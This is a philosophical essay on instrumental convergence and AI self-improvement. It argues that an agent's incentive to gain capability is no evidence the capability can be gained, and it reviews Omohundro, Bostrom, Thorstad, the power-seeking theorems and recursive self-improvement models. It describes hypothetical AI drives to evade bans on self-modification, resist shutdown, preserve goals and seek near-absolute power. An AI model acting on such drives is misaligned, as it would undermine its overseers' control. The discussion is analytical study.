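# Whether a reason to gain capability means the capability can be gained

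## Wanting more capability and being able to get it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as money, raw materials or greater intelligence, serve a wide range of final goals, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do or have something because it serves a further goal. Someone who wants to see the Alps, for example, has an instrumental reason to buy a train ticket. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on instrumental convergence because it seems to let them predict something about a machine without knowing its final goals.

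Self-improvement is one of the means they list most often. It includes an agent changing itself or building a successor, so long as the result is more capable. Capability here means how well an agent can bring about the outcomes it prefers across many tasks, whatever those outcomes are. This is close to how *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), following earlier work, defines intelligence, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

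Many authors have argued that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to become more capable. Whether the agent can do so depends on its attainable capability, which is the level it could reach given its options, resources and surroundings. An agent may have excellent reasons to want a level far above that one.

### Intelligence and final goals

The talk of convergence has behind it the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) sets out this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so a superb planner might devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or working out decimals of pi. Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defends the thesis against people who assume that a smart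 enough AI would work out the right morality and that all would then be well.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. *Orthogonality Thesis*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky, describes a stronger form, in which an agent that pursues a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal.

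The graph can mislead. A point high on it represents a possible agent, but the thesis does not imply that an agent at a lower point could become that one. Fluent speakers of Etruscan are possible, for example, because they once existed, but it does not follow that anyone alive today could become fluent from the surviving inscriptions.

### Why a goal-seeking system would want to improve itself

The best-known argument that machines would try to gain capability comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. He considers any system, whatever its design, that tries to reach a goal by choosing the actions it expects to work best. Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, says that neural networks and theorem provers are subject to the same pressures.

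Such a system can change its own software or hardware. Many changes would damage it, but some would make it better at reaching its goal, and unlike ordinary actions, these would keep helping for as long as the system runs. Omohundro (2008) reasons that because such changes "last forever", they can bring huge benefits, so systems will be highly motivated to discover them and carry them out. Systems will also be motivated to study themselves, since a system that models itself poorly cannot easily tell a helpful change from a harmful one. He concludes that almost all AIs will have "drives" towards self-knowledge and self-improvement, where a drive is a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

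Omohundro's favourite illustration is a robot that wants only to win games of chess. A better search algorithm would help it in every game it plays afterwards. Omohundro (2013) later restates the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives*, weighing the resources an improvement takes against its benefits. The robot uses those resources once, to find and install the improvement, and benefits for the rest of its lifetime, so the sooner it acts the better.

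A little algebra brings out what this reasoning relies on. Let *c* be the one-off cost of the attempt, *b* the benefit per year if it succeeds, *T* the number of years the robot will run, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. Ignoring any harm from a failed attempt, the robot does well to try when

*p* × *b* × *T* > *c*.

Omohundro's argument is forceful because *T* is large. His accounting has no separate entry for *p*, the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the lifetime benefit *bT* is a thousand times the cost, the attempt is worth making even at one chance in five hundred. So a robot can have a very strong incentive to look for improvements even when it is unlikely to find any. If *p* is zero and the robot knows this, it has no reason to make the attempt, although it would still be better off with the algorithm.

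Omohundro expects systems to be careful about changing themselves. A modification that subtly altered the chess robot's goal would ruin its entire future, judged by its current goal. The robot therefore has an instrumental reason to make sure that any improved version or successor still pursues its original final goal (goal preservation). But he is confident that a powerful system will get past obstacles. If engineers block access to its own code, he says, it will look for a way around the barrier. If they instead give it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build proxy agents to do the computations it cannot, or add a new layer of software over its original code and make changes there. Yudkowsky, in *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, likewise expects an advanced AI to search for ways around simple blocks, because it has a "very strong convergent incentive"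 to improve.

Bans on gaining capability are obstacles that people impose. A better design still exists under a ban, and a clever system may find another way to reach it. But if no better design is within the system's means, skill at evading bans won't help it gain capability.

### What Bostrom's statement covers

Omohundro had also argued that such systems would protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources. Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers pioneering and states their underlying idea as a general thesis about useful means. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He calls these means convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances" of success for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

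Bostrom writes about the "attainment" of a means, so he is comparing an agent that has the means with the same agent without it. How the agent got the means plays no part in the comparison. Similarly, winning the lottery would help nearly everyone with nearly everything they want to do, but that isn't evidence about their odds of winning.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's sentence combines two claims. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that having certain things would make it more likely that an agent's final goal is achieved. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He finds that several later authors state convergence only as Goal Realization and then assume, or argue, that Goal Pursuit follows.

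Thorstad thinks that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He also mentions, without pressing the point, that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit treat artificial agents as optimizers of a goal, which may be a poor model of them. Gallow, whom Thorstad cites for separating the two claims, observes that Bostrom urges humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about the means it would use to achieve them.

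That is a fair description of the thesis, though Bostrom's discussion of particular means is more guarded. He says the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on the agent's final goals and situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence, and an agent may prefer to have less intelligence if having more requires time, effort or storage. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

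Bostrom describes one case in which an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly. Its final goals are fairly unbounded, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so to shape the future as it prefers. This case already assumes that the agent has an opportunity to gain capability. In discussing resources, Bostrom also considers an agent without such an opportunity. If rivals have already secured the reachable parts of the cosmos, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonize, even though more resources would serve its goals as well as anyone else's.

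Thorstad himself asks whether AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. For that he needs a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, about how much power agents would seek, and he argues that neither informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish it. He words this claim in terms of what would happen if the pursuit were "successful", so he too leaves open whether the agents get what they seek. That is reasonable given his target, but his division needs extending before it can answer a question about attainable capability.

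### A route, and how far it goes

Two more claims do that. A route is a sequence of actions open to the agent that would lead to the higher capability. Applied to capability, the full set is this:

- *Goal Realization*: being more capable would make the agent more likely to achieve its final goal.
- *Goal Pursuit*: the agent is likely to try to become more capable.
- *Route Exists*: some sequence of actions open to the agent would make it more capable.
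- *Route Leads Far*: by following such a sequence the agent would become very much more capable than it is now.

Suppose Ines and Tomas both want to find a cheap treatment for a parasite that is killing cattle in their district. They have the same talent and schooling, and both want to be better chemists because it would help, but only Ines has a laboratory.

Goal Realization holds for both of them. If Tomas woke up tomorrow as a master chemist, his chances of finding the treatment would rise, if only because a laboratory might hire him. Goal Pursuit may also hold for both, and Tomas may even try harder because he has more to learn. Or he may decide that his time is better spent raising money for Ines, in which case he does not pursue the skill, although having it would still help him.

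The laboratory first matters at Route Exists. Ines runs a reaction, gets tar where she wanted crystals, lowers the temperature and tries again. Tomas can read textbooks and work through problems on paper, which is a route to knowing more chemistry. But much of what Ines is learning comes only from handling materials, and Tomas has a route to that part only if he can get into a laboratory, perhaps by saving up for equipment or finding a job as a technician. That route would be longer and more expensive, but it would still count. If he has no way into a laboratory, wanting the knowledge more will not help him.

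Ines may find that Route Leads Far is false. In her first year she improves quickly because her mistakes are easy to correct. By the fifth year those mistakes are gone, and she cannot distinguish with her instruments the compounds she most needs to tell apart. She has followed a route to improvement, but it ends before she reaches the treatment. How far it takes her depends on the chemistry and the equipment. Someone who knew only how much Ines and Tomas wanted to improve could not tell which of them had the laboratory.

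Conversely, an AI may be able to gain capability but not want to. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because the improved version would threaten the original.

In continuous prose, a writer can easily slide from Goal Pursuit to Route Leads Far. In discussing rapid AI progress, Everitt and colleagues first recall that self-improvement will be an instrumental goal of almost any artificial general intelligence, that is, an AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They say only that this "can lead to" recursive self-improvement, in which each upgrade leaves the system better able to find the next. They then list objections that Walsh raised in 2016, including diminishing returns and a possible upper bound on intelligence, and judge them far from conclusive.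 That dispute is about how far self-improvement can go, and neither side can settle it by pointing out that the system would want to go further.

### Whether the final goal makes a difference

The gap between wanting capability and being able to get it matters most when people use convergence to compare agents with different final goals. They argue, roughly, that any agent would get more of what it wants if it were more capable, so every agent has a reason to improve itself, and so its final goal makes no difference to how capable it can become. If this is right, neither a moral agent nor an immoral one could become more capable than the other because of its motives. There would then be no reason to hope that decency is an advantage in the long run, or to fear that ruthlessness is.

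*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains something close to the first step. It argues that an AI with odd preferences would see that correcting flaws in its prediction machinery helps it steer the world towards its odd ends. Once its preferences had settled, it would have no reason to regard the ends themselves as defective. This is a good argument that accurate prediction is useful to many kinds of agents. The conclusion about capability also requires that the AI can make the correction, and that the correction is no harder and takes no more resources for an AI with one set of ends than for an AI with another.

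Suppose Tomas has a laboratory identical to Ines's, but he wants to poison the cattle and she wants to cure them. Poisoning cattle is probably easier than curing them, but this is a fact about the tractability of the goal, meaning how hard it is for anyone to find actions that achieve it. We can't infer from this how good a chemist either of them could become.

Ines and Tomas both have an instrumental reason to become better chemists. That reason doesn't settle whether, for two agents with the same abilities and resources, a difference in final goals can change which routes to greater capability are open to them, or what they must give up to follow those routes. One can argue either way. The same reactions work for both of them, and a distillation column behaves the same way whatever the product is for. But Ines might refuse to run a painful experiment from which Tomas would learn a great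 deal, and other chemists might share their results with Ines but refuse to deal with Tomas.

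## What arguments from incentives assume about available options

Tomas, the would-be chemist without a laboratory, had an instrumental reason to become a better chemist but perhaps no way to do it. Someone could object that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so if Tomas cannot become a better chemist, he has no reason to. If that is right, and almost every agent does have a reason to gain capability, as Omohundro and Bostrom argue, then almost every agent must be able to gain it, and no separate argument is needed to show that a way exists.

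### Whether reasons require ability

Streumer (2010) defends the premise of this objection in *Reasons, impossibility and efficient steps*, arguing that no one can have a reason to do what they cannot possibly do. By a reason he means a consideration that counts in favour of an action and that the person should take into account when deciding what to do.

One of Streumer's arguments starts from what he calls crazy reasons. It seems absurd to say that Jane, an ordinary human being, has a reason to travel back in time and prevent the crusades, slavery and the two world wars. It seems just as absurd that she has a reason to reach the other side of the world within thirty seconds to prevent a plane crash, or to develop medicines against all known diseases by the end of the week. If we excluded these cases one at a time, with one rule against reasons that require time travel, another against reasons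 that require moving too fast, and so on, the list would have no obvious end. Jane is unable to do any of these things, and Streumer concludes that the simplest explanation is a general rule that reasons require ability.

Critics have replied that Jane does have a reason to prevent slavery. If she somehow became able to do it and did it, nobody would say that she had acted for no reason. Streumer agrees about that case but denies that she has the reason now, while she cannot act on it. He admits that his argument has no force for people who are happy to say that Jane has a reason to travel through time, but he doubts that there are many of them.

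He also makes an argument about deliberation. The crusades, slavery and the world wars caused so much suffering that a reason to prevent them would outweigh nearly any other reason Jane has. If she had to weigh it, she would almost always conclude that she should try to travel back in time. A machine that counted the benefits of omnipotence among its reasons would have the same problem, since those benefits would outweigh its reasons to do its assigned task.

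The philosopher Heuer argues, more permissively, that people can have a reason to do something they cannot do, as long as they can take efficient steps towards doing it. For example, a doctor might have a reason to cure a disease she will never be able to cure, because her experiments bring a cure closer. Streumer answers that Heuer's examples do not undermine his claim, that her view is consistent with his on a plausible reading of "efficient steps", and that his arguments survive her criticisms. The two views might be consistent if a step is efficient only when it makes success more likely, because there are then no efficient steps towards something that cannot happen.

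What someone can do also depends on the time. Suppose Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, and the drive takes half an hour. At eleven he can keep the promise, but he no longer can if he is still at home at a quarter to twelve. Streumer therefore attaches times to his principle, so that Adams has a reason now to do something later only if he can now do it later. This helps with self-improvement, because nobody thinks a machine must be able to become vastly more capable in a single step. It only needs a route that is open to it now. Routes can also close, as they do for Bostrom's latecomer, who finds that rivals have already taken the reachable parts of the cosmos.

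If Streumer is right that reasons require ability, a writer who claims that an agent has a reason to reach some level of capability must first show that the agent can reach it. Otherwise the claim may be false in the same way as the claim about Jane. If reasons do not require ability, an agent may have a reason to reach a level that it cannot reach, so we can't infer from the reason that the agent can reach it. On Heuer's view, the writer must still show that the agent can take efficient steps towards that level, and those steps may stop short of it.

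The objection can look persuasive because it is logically valid. If only people with tickets may board a train, and Leyla is entitled to board, then Leyla has a ticket. But if the only evidence that she is entitled to board is that she badly wants to get to Lisbon, we have learned nothing about whether she has one. Convergence arguments infer a reason to gain a capability from how useful it would be. Like Leyla's wish to be in Lisbon, that usefulness is no evidence that the capability can be gained.

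An exception is the case where an adviser who knows exactly what Tomas can afford tells him that he has most reason to train as a laboratory technician. If Streumer is right, Tomas may infer that he can train as one, and the inference is good because the adviser had already checked his options.

A convergence theorist can make the weaker claim that an agent would have a reason to become more capable if it could. The theorist then keeps most of what Omohundro and Bostrom say about the usefulness of greater capability, but gives up any suggestion that this usefulness is evidence that the agent can become more capable.

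### How reasons pass from ends to means

Suppose the chess robot from Omohundro's argument can improve itself. It has a reason to win at chess, and the convergence theorist infers that it has a reason to look for a better search algorithm. Philosophers disagree about which inferences of this kind are sound. In *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, Kiesewetter and Gertken examine several principles that would justify such inferences. They define a means, roughly, as something the agent can do intentionally and that will help bring about the end. Anyone who counts self-improvement among the robot's means in this sense has already assumed that the robot can improve itself.

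The least controversial principle says that if you have a reason to do something, and you can do it only by doing something else first, you have a reason to do that other thing. A more liberal principle says that if you have a final reason to do something, meaning a reason that doesn't depend on a further end, you have a reason to take every means to it, necessary or not. Convergence arguments often seem to rely on the liberal principle, since greater intelligence is rarely the only way to get something done.

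Kiesewetter and Gertken reject the liberal principle because it produces too many reasons. It implies that someone who has promised a friend a birthday surprise has a reason to cut off his own hand and present it to the friend, since that would keep the promise. It also implies that a president with a mild headache has a reason to launch a nuclear missile that would kill her and hundreds of thousands of others, since that would end the headache. Defenders of the principle say that these reasons exist but are so heavily outweighed that it would be misleading to mention them. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that even if we agree beforehand to count the weakest reasons, it still seems false that the president has a reason to launch the missile. They add that it is not generally odd to mention outweighed reasons. For example, we can say there is a reason to save one valuable painting even when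 there is far more reason to save a thousand others.

An alternative proposal is that a reason to reach an end is also a reason to take any means that is a necessary part of an optimal way of reaching it. Beyond that, there is only a general reason to take some means or other, not a reason to take each one. How good a means is depends on how reliably it works, how many resources it uses, and how it fits with the agent's other final reasons.

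If a robot's reasons depend on its other options, knowing that a chess robot could rewrite its search algorithm is not enough to show that it has a reason to do so. Perhaps it could download a book of openings immediately and without risk, while the rewrite would take a year and might corrupt its goal. We therefore need to list the robot's options and their drawbacks before drawing conclusions about its reasons.

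Kiesewetter and Gertken also discuss what happens when reasons pass along a chain of means. Suppose you have a reason to make your friend happy, and buying him a present would do that. You could pay for the present by stealing his money, and you could steal his money by killing him. A reason to make him happy shouldn't give you a reason to kill him, so their liberal principle lets only final reasons be passed on. Convergence arguments often follow similar chains, from the goal to intelligence, from intelligence to computing power and from computing power to money. Each step can look sensible even when the whole plan defeats its purpose, as when a gardener who wants a prize for her roses sells them to pay for a greenhouse.

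### Why trying can pay when success is unlikely

A defender of convergence may not care whether philosophers would call these considerations reasons. What matters, the defender might say, is that the agent will try. For a total gain *G*, a chance of success *p* and a cost *c*, the chess robot's test for whether to try becomes

*p* × *G* > *c*.

Suppose the gain is 100 and an attempt costs 2. At *p* = 0.01, an attempt brings in 1 on average, so the agent does better not to try. At *p* = 0.05, it brings in 5 on average, for an average profit of 3, even though 19 out of 20 attempts fail.

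If the gain is instead 1,000,000 and the chance of success is 0.0001, with the cost still at 2, the attempt brings in 100 on average, for a profit of 98. So the agent should try, although it will fail 9,999 times out of 10,000. Compared with the attempt at *p* = 0.05, the average profit is more than thirty times larger and success is five hundred times less likely, so the incentive to gain something can grow stronger while the chance of gaining it falls.

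A persistent agent would eventually succeed if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, but more attempts do not help if there is nothing to find. Suppose the robot thinks there is one chance in a hundred that a better algorithm is available to it. If there is one, each search has an even chance of finding it. If finding it is worth 1,000,000 and each search uses up 2 in the same units, the first search is clearly worthwhile. Each failure roughly halves the robot's confidence that there is anything to find, and it should give up after twelve failures. If its initial estimate was right, then in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred it will sensibly carry out all twelve searches and find nothing.

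An agent's effort to gain a capability is sometimes evidence that the capability can be gained. If a well-informed agent spends 500,000 on an attempt to gain 1,000,000, it must think it has at least an even chance of succeeding, and we might trust its judgment. But we would be relying on what the agent knows about its options. Inventors worked on perpetual-motion machines for centuries, and they were right that one would be useful, but such a machine is impossible to build.

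An attempt that falls short may also be worth something. Take the case in which success would bring a gain of 100, trying uses resources worth 2, and the chance of success is 0.01, so that trying is not worthwhile. If failure still leaves the agent with small improvements worth 3, the average return rises to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, which makes trying worthwhile. This fits Heuer's idea that being able to get closer to a goal can matter even when one cannot reach it. The agent then has a motive to pursue a very high level of capability, but no assurance that it will get much beyond where it started.

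### Power as a position on a map

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal arguments for convergence with theorems. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known ones. It represents the agent's world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. A reward function, which assigns a number to each state, represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

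They then define a quantity called POWER, which measures how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of possible goals. In Thorstad's presentation, the POWER of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions *R*, of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s* if its reward function is *R*. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power concerns what the agent can do next, not how good its present state is. The fraction in front turns total future reward into something like an average per step. If the agent moves at once to a state worth *r* and stays there forever, the formula gives *r* for that reward function.

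For example, an agent might start at a point where one road leads to A and another to B. From A it can reach only one end state, and from B it can reach any of three. Once in an end state, it stays there forever. Only end states carry rewards, and each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

At A the agent can get only one reward, which averages 1/2. At B it can choose the best of three, which averages 3/4. These averages are the POWER of each state. From the start, the agent can reach all four end states, and each is equally likely to be the best, so going to B is optimal with probability 3/4.

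One figure of 3/4 is the chance that A's reward falls below the best reward at B, and the other is the average value of that best reward. They are equal here because A's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, so its chance of falling below any level in that range equals that level. For example, it has a 0.6 chance of falling below 0.6.

Now let us close some roads.

| Map | POWER of B | Chance that the best reachable end state lies through B |
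|---|---|---|
| All roads open | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Two of B's three exits closed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Road from the start to B closed | 3/4 | 0 |

Removing two of the exits from B makes B less useful, so the agent goes there less often. Removing the path to B doesn't change how useful B is, since an agent placed at B would do as well as before, whatever its rewards. But an agent at the start can no longer reach B, and changing its rewards won't help. Whoever specifies the environment decides whether a path to B exists before anyone calculates POWER.

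Thorstad singles out two results that Turner and colleagues prove. Suppose one state offers all the futures that a second state offers, perhaps with the states relabelled, and possibly more. The first result is that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second. "Most" means that, whatever probabilities we began with, at least as many shufflings favour the first state as favour the second. The second result is that an action leading to a region with more futures in this sense tends to be optimal at least as often as an action leading to the smaller region, provided that the agent cannot get into either region some other way.

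Turner and colleagues apply their argument mainly to shutdown. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so it has very few possible futures, and optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown. They say that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". That proviso is right, because we still have to check whether the agent has any way to stop them. They also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

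Even when every option is available, agents do not always head for the state with the most POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal only 1/3 of the time and the second 2/3 of the time. The same numbers arise if an agent chooses between two states, C and D, where C leads directly to two end states and D leads to a third end state and, by a longer route, to C's two. D has more POWER because an agent there can reach three end states, while an agent at C can reach only two. But because the route to C's end states is longer through D, an agent that prefers to arrive even slightly sooner should choose D only when the third end state is the best, which happens 1/3 of the time.

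### Resources that pay for themselves

Another set of theorems, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), deals with acquiring resources. The paper models a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent has put there, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. Resources need not be physical. For example, a technology can count as a resource if it lets the agent turn some resources into others.

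The agent chooses the best strategy from a set that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Feasible, which contains every sequence of actions and allocations that the rules of the universe permit. The agent therefore considers every strategy it could carry out and no others.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a strategy within a region a cheap lunch if it produces new resources and eventually replaces any it needed to get started. The paper's example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. Suppose a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent does not care about, and the resources from it would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any from that region. Then every optimal strategy involves extracting resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it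 gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

The paper illustrates this with a toy world made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it cares about a region containing two 0s but not about a neighbouring region of two bits, it burns both neighbouring bits and uses the energy to turn its own 0s into 1s.

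If we change the rules so that the neighbouring bits will not burn, two units of energy would still help the agent exactly as much as before. But the agent will have to burn one of its own 0s to turn the other into a 1, so it ends up with one 1 instead of two. It gets less only because we changed what it can do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their framework describes what a sufficiently powerful agent would do in certain scenarios, "assuming it could find some way to do it". They add that perfect maximization would require something close to omniscience, so their results may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm could find. Self-improvement is hard to represent in the model because the agent is separate from the universe it acts on. A rule could let the agent act more often once it has certain resources, as a stand-in for extra computing power. They describe such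 devices as somewhat ad hoc, and whoever writes the rule would be deciding that more computing power is available and how much it helps.

For energy, the paper does give evidence that agents outside its model can gain more than they use. Each square metre of land on Earth receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores roughly a hundred million joules more on an average square metre. People already collect a surplus from these sources. This is a good argument that a powerful agent could gain resources on Earth, and it relies on physics and human experience, not on how much the agent wants the energy.

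### Agents with a good shot at great power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats the question more generally by representing an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

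This lets Tarsney compare some situations without knowing what the agent wants. He considers an agent with random goals that maximizes expected utility, which means it weighs how good each outcome is by how likely it is. We assume that the agent cares about some difference between outcomes, and that its goals are otherwise no more likely to favor one outcome than another. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can do a little better whatever its goal, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

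Tarsney's results cover, among other things, gaining information, which for him includes cognitive self-improvements that let an agent learn more from evidence it already has. Free information never takes away a lottery, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned. But this follows only if the information is free and the agent can get it. He notes that real options nearly always involve trade-offs, so one will rarely offer everything another does and more.

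He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which ones agents with random goals will prefer. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one situation, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest with a chance of 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first situation, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants one outcome prefers the second, where that outcome has a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which situation is more attractive therefore depends on the agent's goal.

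This limit matters less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would prefer any other situation to that one. Absolute power may well be impossible, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Convergence is therefore more useful for predicting what future AI systems are likely to do if they have superhuman capabilities that give them "a good shot" at near-absolute power. It may be of little use if they live in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and no agent can hope for close to total control.

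Tarsney considers an agent that can accept its present prospects or run a risk to improve them. Suppose its present prospects are worth 0.4 to it, great power would be worth 0.9, and a failed bid would leave it with nothing. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of success is above 4/9. At one chance in ten thousand it would be foolish, unlike the earlier attempt at the same odds, because the agent now loses everything it had if it fails. These chances are written into the decision tree before anyone works out what the agent will choose. An agent with a good chance of gaining great power is therefore assumed to have a route to it that works fairly often. Tarsney would most like to see someone work out how likely agents are to seek power when success is improbable and they would lose a lot by failing.

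### Thorstad's objections and some replies

Thorstad mostly criticizes Turner and colleagues' theorems for what they leave out about motivation. Turner and colleagues argue that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but Thorstad says this is the wrong premise, because he wants to know whether agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. For example, an agent that tries to be in the best possible position to save the whales is seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense without threatening anyone.

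One of Thorstad's objections starts from the fact that shutdown is a single state. Suppose we replace it with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more futures than all the other states combined, so Turner and colleagues' own theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. It would follow that we could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad sympathizes with the reply that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, but he thinks this reply undermines the original argument, because we could then no longer infer much about shutdown from the fact that it is only one state.

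Instead of counting states, a defender can compare ranges of lotteries, as Tarsney does. If an active agent can imitate a shut-down one by doing nothing, staying active offers everything that shutdown offers, however finely we divide the states. Likewise, if an agent outside Dreamland can enter whenever it likes, waiting outside leaves it with every option it would have inside. This reply works only if the agent can wait. In Thorstad's version, it must choose immediately among Dreamland and two rooms, and none of the three offers everything the others do. So the two sides can agree about the agent's goals and still reach different answers if they disagree about which moves it can make.

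Thorstad also denies that shuffling an agent's rewards tells us how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped those numbers he would rob her, but it does not follow that he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. The best defence of shuffling is that it represents our ignorance of an agent's goals before we have any evidence about them. Tarsney uses it this way, and says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He adds that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

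In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) repeats a complaint that agents in these discussions are both very wise and very foolish. They are wise enough to overcome humanity from a weak starting position and against active opposition, but too foolish to appreciate the reasons against doing so. Thorstad focuses on the foolishness, arguing that simple models of reward-seeking are too crude for such sophisticated agents. But the wisdom is also an assumption, and no theorem about what an agent would do with the ability to defeat humanity can show how it gained that ability.

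Defenders of these arguments can reply that their theorems concern what an agent would do if it had certain options, not whether it has them. Such theorems do seem useful. An engineer deciding whether to give a system access to its own code needs to know what the system would do with the access, even if she thinks it unlikely to find an improvement. But to conclude that the system will become much more capable, she also needs to know how much improvement it can get from a given amount of effort, and whether later improvements will be harder to find than earlier ones.

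## When each improvement makes the next one harder

Ines, the chemist with a laboratory, improved more slowly once she had corrected her easiest mistakes. Each further unit of effort brought a smaller gain than the last, which economists call diminishing returns. But Ines was also becoming a better chemist, and that helped her with the problems that remained. An AI that works on its own design likewise uses up the easy improvements while getting better at finding the hard ones. Its progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

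### A model of self-improvement

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. A simple version has one quantity, the system's capability *A*, and two exponents. The exponent λ measures how fast research output rises with capability, so when *A* doubles, the system does 2^λ times as much research in a year. The exponent β measures how fast progress gets harder, so when *A* doubles, the next improvement of a given percentage takes 2^β times as much research. Together they give

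growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β),

where the growth rate is a percentage per year and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. Resources from outside, such as computers and human staff, stay fixed.

Self-improvement speeds up if the returns parameter, r = λ/β, is above 1, because research output then grows faster than difficulty. It slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose β is 1, so that each doubling of capability makes the next doubling twice as hard. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. At r = 0.7, doubling the capability raises research output only 1.62 times, so the next doubling takes about 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

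| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 8 years | 30 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3 months | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 7.7 years. Nothing becomes infinitely capable, so the model must fail before then, but the equation doesn't show when. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a model of this kind from 1960 that fitted historical world population and implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

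With other values of β, each doubling takes 2^(β(1 − r)) times as long as the last. So r determines whether progress speeds up, and β affects how sharply.

### Slow, unprofitable and impossible improvement

At r = 0.7, the system can reach any level of capability. After thirty years it is about a thousand times as capable as it was at the start, and eight years later it is two thousand times as capable. Its percentage growth keeps falling, but it gains more units of capability each year than the year before. Thorstad distinguishes these two ways of measuring growth, and people who disagree about whether a system is "accelerating" may only be using different measures.

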